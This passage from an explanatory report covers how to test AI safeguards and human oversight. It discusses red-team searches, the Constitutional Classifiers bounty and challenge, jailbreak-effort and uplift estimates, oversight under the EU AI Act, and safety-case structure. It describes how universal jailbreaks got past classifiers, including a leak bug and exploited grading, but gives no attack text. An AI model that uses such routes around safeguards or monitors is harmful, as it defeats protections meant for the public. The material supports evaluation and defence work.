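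Someone also has to check a red-team finding by repeating it on the version named in the claim and confirming that the case was routine. A confirmed finding refutes only the claim that the assistant never fails. The supplier could still be right that the assistant rarely errs on letters from doctors who are not trying to trick it.

### Writing down what a clean search supports

When a red team finds no failures, the claim this supports is limited by the team's skill, time, access and tools. The hospital might report that five people, each with two years' experience of testing language models, spent 200 hours trying to get version 3.1 to mark routine cases urgent. They knew how the assistant worked, saw immediately how it marked each case and could use AI to write letters. Two consultants checked the cases, and none of the letters got a routine case marked urgent.

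The hospital then has to compare the red team with the people it is worried about. A patient who wants an early appointment probably has less skill and far less than 200 hours, so the result is fairly reassuring. The same result would be much less reassuring for a public chatbot, which many people may try to break for fun or money.

Outsiders can check such a claim only if the report identifies the system version and its settings, the target, the definition of success and the grader. The report should also describe the searchers' experience, pay, access, tools and feedback, how their hours were measured, and any changes the developer made during the test. It should account for every finding submitted, including those the developer rejected. A developer can test the searchers' skill by planting a known flaw, as researchers do in audits for hidden objectives. If the team misses the planted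 flaw, its clean result is weak evidence that the system meets the requirement.

### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025, Anthropic published an unusually detailed clean result in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The paper describes separate models that read a user's request and the main model's reply and block harmful content. They were designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

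Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme and gave them ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six questions, but none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five.

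In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge. The announcement page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), later reported that the safeguards held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions.

| | Bounty programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
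| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading during the challenge |
| Largest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The two results conflict only if the first is taken to show that no universal jailbreak existed. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate per hour of searching. By the rule of three, a clean search of 4,720 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 1,600 hours (less than a year's work for one person). One find in 3,700 hours is well within that limit. If the rate was the same in both events, a single find had a 44% chance of occurring in the challenge rather than the earlier search. The calculation is rough because real searchers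 learn from their failures and copy one another, but it suggests that luck alone could explain the difference, even without the changes in questions, participants and feedback.

A large, paid group could not find a universal jailbreak under the bounty's rules. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the bounty did not show that the safeguards were usable in a product.

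The count of zero also depends on what is treated as part of the system. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers alone, but a claim about the whole system would have to include it.

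Grading introduced errors in the other direction. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the scoring rules, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested. Anthropic also had reason to think the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could check their answers with the grader, which someone building a weapon could not do, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of repairing them. These are good reasons not to infer that a novice could get the same help in a week, but the challenge still disproved the claim that no universal jailbreak existed.

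### What later tests found

Anthropic had also tested an updated version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them, as *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both found.

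*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports human red teaming of four successive designs. It counts a finding as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would. The oldest design had 13 such findings in 695,000 attempts. The newest had one in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The newest design also refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so this result, unlike the bounty's, describes a system people could use.

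The rate of high-risk findings fell from about 19 to 5 per million attempts. But if the newest design had been no better than the oldest, red-teamers would still have had about a 12% chance of making at most one finding. The counts therefore suggest an improvement but don't establish its size. They also don't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, because nearly all ordinary users ask harmless questions.

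The lesson of 2025 also applied to one of the intermediate designs. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it and found no jailbreak that got every question answered. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Effort as a measure of safeguards

If skilled testers eventually break every system, a pass-or-fail result cannot distinguish a weak system from a strong one, but the time they need can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly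 known weakness. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, or about 40 times as much effort.

These figures measure how long one expert took to find a first way past the safeguards. Another expert might have been quicker or luckier, and two systems are too few to establish a trend for the whole industry. The institute also found that progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, its researcher Xander Davies (2025) gave times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. A developer that quotes the seven hours therefore has to name the category of misuse and the kind of access.

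A developer also can't assume that a more capable model will take longer to break. In data from a public competition, the institute found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. It attributes stronger safeguards mostly to the work companies put into them.

The time an expert takes to discover an attack is also a poor guide to how long later attackers will need. If the expert publishes the method, the next person may need only minutes. As AI tools take over more of the search, a person can make more attempts per hour of work, so figures from 2025 may overstate the effort needed now.

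Money is one alternative, because it can include both labour and computing. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. The $14,000 result is also limited by the effort spent, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with $20,000.

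### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Whether seven hours or $14,000 is enough depends on how much effort attackers will put in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could relate red-team effort to attacker effort. Experts first write a representative set of dangerous requests. Red-teamers then try to get the AI system to answer them, and the developer plots each person's successes against the hours spent. An "uplift model" converts these curves into the additional harm the AI system is likely to cause each year.

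The model multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. It treats safeguards as a delay:

P_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = P_without(*r*/*Q*)

P_with and P_without are the chances of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. An attacker who needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* answers a day takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time spent evading them, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and more attackers will have given up by then.

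Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and each needs 250 answers for a 1% chance of success. At five answers a day, this takes 50 days without safeguards. If 40% persist that long, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.04 a year. Suppose the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 100 days. The attempt then takes 150 days. If only 5% persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.005 a year. If novices with no AI at all would succeed 0.002 times a year, the system adds 0.003 successes a year with safeguards and 0.038 without them.

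The red team supplied only the 100-day figure, so experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the harm and the attackers' persistence. If 15% of novices persisted for 150 days, the added risk would be 0.013, more than four times as high, even with the same red-team result. A clean red-team result makes the calculation harder because it gives only a minimum evasion time, so the developer has to guess how the curve continues.

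Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. The most troubling assumption is that attempts are independent, because a single published jailbreak could remove the 100 days for everyone at once and raise the expected number of successes from 0.005 back to 0.04.

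Their answer is to keep red teaming after release and to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary and concede it would be too slow if someone could cause the harm in a few days. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not change how many people try to cause the harm, which seems optimistic.

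Three other assumptions are that the number of attempts is fixed, that each success takes at least two weeks, and that AI affects the risk only by saving time. But AI might also persuade people to start a project they would otherwise have thought impossible, or help them past a step they could never have managed alone. A developer can raise the estimates to allow for this, but red-team hours do not show how far to raise them.

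The remaining two are that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they benefit from only a fixed number of answers a day. In Anthropic's bounty programme, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest. A real attacker could use the AI system for the easy questions and look elsewhere for the rest. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting red-teamers choose the order of requests, which makes their task easier than a novice's.

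The safety case also requires red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the developer. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. FAR.AI's result for the two strongest models extends only to $14,000, so it would not cover every novice.

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It is still useful because a developer using it must write down a figure for how persistent it thinks attackers are, which others can then dispute. The developer should publish the red-team curves alongside the final estimate so that readers can distinguish its measurements from the experts' inputs.

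### Severity and duplicate findings

Counting findings gives a minor lapse the same weight as a universal jailbreak. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broad their scope is and how easy they are to use. By the same reasoning, a phrase that gets any referral marked urgent is more serious than one that works for a single rare illness. Severity matters a great deal to a claim that the system is safe enough, but not to a claim that it never fails, because any failure would disprove that.

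If ten searchers report the same weakness, the supplier has one fault to repair but also learns that the fault is easy to find. A report should therefore give both the total number of findings and the number of distinct ones. Somebody has to decide which findings are distinct, since two very different letters may exploit the same fault.

The overlap between two red teams' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 may be about half of all the faults, which would put the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five would remain.

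That estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Red-team findings rarely fit the second assumption. If there are ten obvious faults and a thousand obscure ones, both teams may find the same ten, and the estimate of remaining faults will be zero. If two teams search the same area and find almost entirely different faults, they have probably missed many more, unless they divided the work between them. The hospital can therefore rely on the method more to show that a search is incomplete than to confirm that it is complete.

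### Whether a fix closes a class of failures

If the supplier blocks the exact phrase that fooled the assistant, a patient can try a synonym. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes this problem mathematically. If there are infinitely many possible attacks and each round of repairs blocks one more, every attack is eventually blocked, but at any given time some attack still works. If the number of attacks is finite, each has a repair, and no repair undoes an earlier one, the defender finishes after a finite number of rounds. The supplier could plausibly finish with the few file formats that the hospital's scanner produces, but it cannot cover every possible wording by blocking one at a time.

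Developers can also redesign a safeguard to address a whole class of weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues sorted weaknesses in the oldest classifiers into two classes and changed the design to address both. Red-teamers then made two high-risk findings in 226,000 attempts on the new design. This rate was lower than before, but the two findings refute any claim that the redesign blocked every route of attack.

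To test whether a repair covers a class of attacks, evaluators need attacks that its designers have not seen. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each successful jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers to test the repair process. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a harder test for software repairs. In its 576-round experiment, an attacking AI agent sees the defender's repair and tries to get round it. The defender wins a round only if the repaired software is secure and still works. The researchers separately check whether a different attack succeeds once the original one no longer works.

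The hospital could do the same by showing the red team each fix and asking for another letter that fools the assistant. It would also have to rerun the ordinary referrals, in case the fix makes the assistant mark urgent letters as routine.

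## Testing whether human oversight works

When a letter misleads the assistant, the patient depends on the nurse to notice. The hospital's contract therefore requires meaningful human oversight, and the EU AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems. A supplier that cites the nurse's review as a safeguard against the assistant's remaining errors needs evidence that the nurse catches them.

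### What Article 14 asks for

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It will apply from the same dates as Article 15. Overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. The article's only numerical requirement is that when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

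A provider can enable a nurse to reverse a mark by adding a button to the screen, but that doesn't ensure the nurse will press it for the right letters. Even someone who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong mark. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, criticised the draft Act for requiring effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it, but conceded that a law for every sector could perhaps do no more. The final text still sets no level of performance.

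In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework covers whether overseers have the right information, detect the relevant cues, interpret them correctly, have the power and skill to act, and have a workable action available. For the hospital, these conditions amount to four testable questions.

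| Question | Evidence about process | Evidence about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the nurse notice a wrong mark? | A training certificate | The share of wrong marks the nurse questions |
| Does the nurse understand the error? | Instructions for use | Whether the nurse can say what the assistant misread |
| Does the nurse intervene in time? | A button that changes the mark | The share of corrections made before the patient joins a waiting list |
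| Does this hold at the real workload? | A staffing plan | The same three measures at the end of a normal shift |

A nurse cannot change an AI system's decision without an override button, but the EU's data protection supervisor warns that simply adding a human to a decision "does not inherently ensure better outcomes" (EDPS, 2025).

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. When a nurse checks an AI's marks, changing a wrong mark is a hit and changing a right one is a false alarm. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a nurse who reversed every mark would catch every error.

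Two things determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well the nurse can tell wrong marks from right ones. The threshold is how much doubt the nurse needs before intervening. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, as Φ⁻¹ does in the formula for randomised smoothing. A d′ of zero means the nurse changes right and wrong marks at the same rate.

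Suppose the assistant errs on 2% of referrals, and the nurse catches 60% of those errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct marks. The nurse's d′ is about 1.9, far better than guessing. Over 10,000 letters, the results are as follows:

| | Assistant alone | Assistant and nurse |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's errors that remain | 200 | 80 |
| Correct marks wrongly overturned | 0 | 490 |
| Total errors | 200 (2%) | 570 (5.7%) |

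The nurse nearly triples the number of errors because there are 49 correct marks for every wrong one. For an assistant with error rate *e* and a nurse with hit rate *h*, oversight reduces the number of errors only if the false-alarm rate is below *he*/(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 2% and a hit rate of 60%, the limit is 0.6 × 0.02/0.98, or about 1.2%.

The hospital can't reach that limit just by telling the nurse to intervene less often, because a nurse who demands more evidence before changing a mark also catches fewer errors. In the standard model, which assumes bell curves of equal width, a nurse who cut false alarms to 0.5% without getting better at telling errors from correct marks would catch only about 25% of errors and would introduce about as many as they fixed. The best possible threshold would reduce the total from 200 errors to about 186. To do much better, the nurse needs to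 distinguish errors from correct marks more accurately, perhaps with more time or a clearer screen.

At these hit and false-alarm rates, the same nurse would reduce total errors if the assistant erred on more than 7.7% of letters. A test of the nurse is therefore evidence about the nurse working with one version of the assistant. If an update makes the assistant more accurate, oversight that used to reduce errors can start to add them.

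These totals treat all errors as equally bad, but the hospital has good reason to weigh them differently. The rule about which marks the nurse may change can then matter as much as the nurse's skill. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 letters are urgent, and 50 of the assistant's 200 errors are urgent letters marked routine. If the nurse may change marks in both directions, missed urgent referrals rise from 50 to about 68. If the nurse may only change routine marks to urgent, they fall to 20, but needless early appointments increase by about 440. That is worthwhile if the hospital considers a missed urgent referral at least 15 times as bad as a needless early appointment.

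### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, the nurse overlooks a symptom because the assistant did not flag it. In a commission error, the nurse follows a wrong mark even though the letter contradicts it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed bad advice. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials and differed in signs of race, such as their names. When the suggestions favoured candidates of one race, participants favoured them too.

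*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, run by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay money, then trained models to predict the results from personal details. Each professional then chose between two applicants for a job or loan, twelve times, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had actually performed.

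Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The warning made no visible difference, as the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

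Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals overrode the AI no more often when its advice was discriminatory, so their interventions did little to separate bad advice from good.

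The experiment paid people for choosing strong performers, not for preventing discrimination, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The result is therefore realistic for employers that add oversight without changing what they reward, but it is weaker evidence about overseers whose job is to look for discrimination. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The hospital could give its nurses this guidance as written examples.

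Telling overseers to be more sceptical would help the people in the Washington experiment but could harm those who already override the system too often. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors, but finds inconsistent benefits from two other remedies, training and displaying the system's confidence.

### Comparing the pair with each working alone

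To show that a nurse is an effective safeguard on an AI assistant, the supplier has to compare the decisions the nurse and assistant make together with those the assistant makes alone. A finding that nurses make better decisions with the assistant than without it shows only that the assistant helps the nurse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons across 106 experiments with 370 results. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine studies that used different measures. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the nurse does.

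The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments in the review, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

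That is awkward for Article 14, because organisations often buy an AI system hoping it will outperform their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it.

Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, containing 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its output, whereas the 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations. Neither finding settles whether explanations help, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers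 at each stage.

Both analyses found very large differences between studies, so the hospital can't predict its nurses' performance from an average. But the analyses do show which comparison to make, and it is easy to make. The software can record the assistant's mark before the nurse sees it, and consultants can then judge both that mark and the final one.

### A trial of the whole arrangement

A breast screening trial in Sweden provides much better evidence that people and AI can work well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

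| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% (95% interval 76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported arrangement found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

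The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers had set the criterion that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under the standard arrangement. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement passed. This supports the claim that it is not much worse on that measure, but leaves open whether it is better.

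Separate tests of the AI and the radiologists could not have established this. As in the hotel review and bird examples, the same AI accuracy can lead to a loss with one group of people and a gain with another. Separate tests also don't capture how radiologists read differently when they see the AI's marks, or when they know that nobody else will read the image. The trial included all these effects, at the real workload and with cancer as rare as it is in ordinary screening. Random assignment made the two groups of women comparable, and the follow-up revealed cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

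The trial is incomplete evidence for human oversight because it had no group that relied on the AI alone. It shows that the new arrangement works at least as well as the old one, but not how much the radiologists contributed by correcting the AI. The result also comes from one AI system in one screening programme, so a hospital with a different assistant would need its own trial. That trial could randomly assign letters to a nurse alone or to a nurse with the assistant, then follow the patients to see who turned out to be seriously ill.

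### When the workload doubles

A trial measures how well oversight works at the workload the researchers used. Suppose a nurse in the trial reads 60 letters in four hours, or one every four minutes. If the hospital later sends 120 letters in the same time, the nurse has two minutes for each, and the original hit rate may no longer apply.

Software developers have already had a similar experience. When a programmer proposes a change to a program, a colleague normally reviews it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had roughly doubled it. The total number of changes was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about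 twice as much to read.

The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment. The company measured success by the number of completed changes per developer, which did not reflect any of these shifts.

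Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also still have read the code. The study shows that oversight shrank, but it doesn't measure how much protection the company lost.

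The decline may not be the same everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans continued to review about 80% of changes without detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. All of these figures are counts of reviews, and testing whether reviewers still notice errors requires knowing where the errors are.

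### Planting errors to measure vigilance

The hospital could test the nurse's oversight by putting old letters with deliberately wrong marks into the nurse's queue and counting how many the nurse corrects. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The software would have to remove each planted letter afterwards so that none affected a real appointment.

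Planting errors means consultants have fewer letters to check. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 ordinary letters contain about 20 wrong marks, and consultants would have to read all 1,000 to find them. If the nurse caught 12 of the 20, the nurse's true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%. With 200 planted errors and 120 catches, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%, and the consultants need to agree only on the 200 letters.

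Planting errors doesn't measure how often the nurse raises false alarms, but the hospital can estimate that rate from ordinary work. In the earlier example, the nurse changed the marks on 610 of 10,000 letters, and 120 of those changes were correct. Consultants could find the other 490, which were false alarms, by reading only the 610 letters whose marks the nurse changed.

The method is most useful for tracking vigilance over time. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A hit rate that falls towards the end of each shift would show that this applies to the hospital's own staff, and the hospital could then shorten the shifts and measure again.

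However, planting errors can change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. If one letter in ten has a wrong mark instead of one in fifty, the nurse has more reason to be suspicious and will probably intervene more readily. Planting at a realistic rate avoids this but takes longer, since 200 planted errors at one in fifty require about 10,000 letters. Nurses may also learn to recognise the planted letters, for instance by their old dates.

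A more basic limit is that the test covers only errors someone has thought to plant. A nurse may reliably catch a stroke marked routine and still miss the subtle mistakes of a new version of the assistant. Planting real errors from the current version helps, but the hospital can plant only those somebody has already found. A high score therefore shows only that the nurse is paying attention and can catch the kinds of errors that were planted. A low score is more conclusive, because a nurse who misses obvious planted errors is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

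### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green reads the evidence as showing that people mostly cannot do what these rules expect. The rules still make a flawed system look acceptable, and they let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the damage it does by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the problem.

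Green would shift much of the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and also looks to institutions for the remedy, but wants to design human oversight around that fallibility. Laux separates people who can influence a decision as it is made, like the nurse, from people who review decisions afterwards, like an auditor who reads the system's logs. People in either group may lack competence or have bad incentives. Because any single overseer may fail, Laux proposes safeguards that include collective decisions, limited terms for overseers and a duty to give reasons.

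Supporters of Article 14 can also reply that the law does not offer oversight as a substitute for a sound system, because it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. The Swedish trial is also evidence against the claim that people and AI always work badly together. But neither reply answers Green's objection when nobody has measured the overseer's performance. An agency can then meet a vague duty by formally appointing an overseer and providing a stop button, which gives official approval to a flawed system.

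Green's demand for evidence before adoption is therefore reasonable for the hospital too, even without a public vote. The selective version of the assistant missed 40 of every 100 urgent referrals. Its supplier could say that a trained nurse reads every letter, but if the nurse catches 60% of those errors, 16 of every 100 urgent patients still end up in the routine pile. The cautious version would have missed five without a nurse.

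## How a safety case joins evidence into an argument

To work out how many urgent patients the assistant and the nurse miss between them, the hospital has to combine an accuracy test with a trial of the nurse. It also has to explain why those results will still apply to next year's letters, and why the remaining misses are acceptable. A safety case puts this reasoning in writing so that others can check each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The paper starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe, so a developer without a convincing argument has failed to make the case, even if nobody has found a fault.

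### A safety case for the referral assistant

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an item, such as a test report, that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. A case also needs a context, meaning the conditions in which the claim applies, and usually relies on unproven assumptions.

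Suppose the supplier improves the cautious version of the assistant until version 3.2 passes the hospital's accuracy test. A small safety case for it might look like this:

- Top claim: no more than 2% of patients with urgent referrals miss an early appointment.
  - Context: version 3.2, adult letters from the forty practices, and a nurse who reads every letter and may change a routine mark to urgent but not the reverse.
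  - Assumption: the two consultants who judge the test letters can recognise an urgent one.
  - Claim 1: the whole letter reaches the assistant and the nurse. Evidence: a proof that the software never drops a page, and a check of the scanners.
  - Claim 2: the assistant marks at least 95% of urgent letters urgent. Evidence: the accuracy test.
  - Claim 3: the nurse corrects at least 60% of the urgent letters that the assistant marks routine. Evidence: a trial with planted errors at the normal workload.
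  - Claim 4: everyone marked urgent gets an early appointment. Evidence: appointment records, the number of needless urgent marks, and the red team's results.
  - Claim 5: claims 1 to 4 will stay true. Evidence: the supplier's agreement to announce every update, and monthly checks on new letters.

The argument joining the five claims is mostly arithmetic. If the assistant misses at most 5% of urgent letters and the nurse overlooks at most 40% of those, then at most 2% of urgent letters (0.05 × 0.4) stay in the routine pile. Claims 1, 4 and 5 cover other ways an urgent patient could miss an appointment. The hospital's clinical leaders set the 2% limit and have to defend it.

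Buhl and colleagues say that the objective of a safety case must be an outcome. "The supplier followed the standard" could serve as evidence, but the case would still need an explanation of why following the standard keeps patients safe.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally provided assurance by following specific rules for product design. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question those rules, because a company could follow them all without assessing its system as a whole. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain passed regulations in 1992 that required offshore operators to produce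 safety cases. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues report, on 2014 evidence, that the safety cases for three-quarters of British military aircraft used this notation.

AI developers have a further reason to prefer an argument to a list of rules, since nobody yet knows which rules would make a highly capable model safe. Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues proposed four types of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for advanced AI. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument is that external measures, such as containment and monitoring, would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, which is an alignment claim. A deference argument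 relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect developers to rely less on inability arguments and more on the other types as models become more capable. A deference argument would leave most of the problem unsolved, because someone would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy. The hospital's case doesn't fit any of the four types well, because the danger there is an ordinary mistake.

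### An inability argument step by step

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model could not enable an unskilled criminal to shut down a hospital's computer network. The argument starts with a risk model, an account of who might cause the harm, how, and where the AI would make a difference. Security experts identify the steps the criminal could not manage alone.

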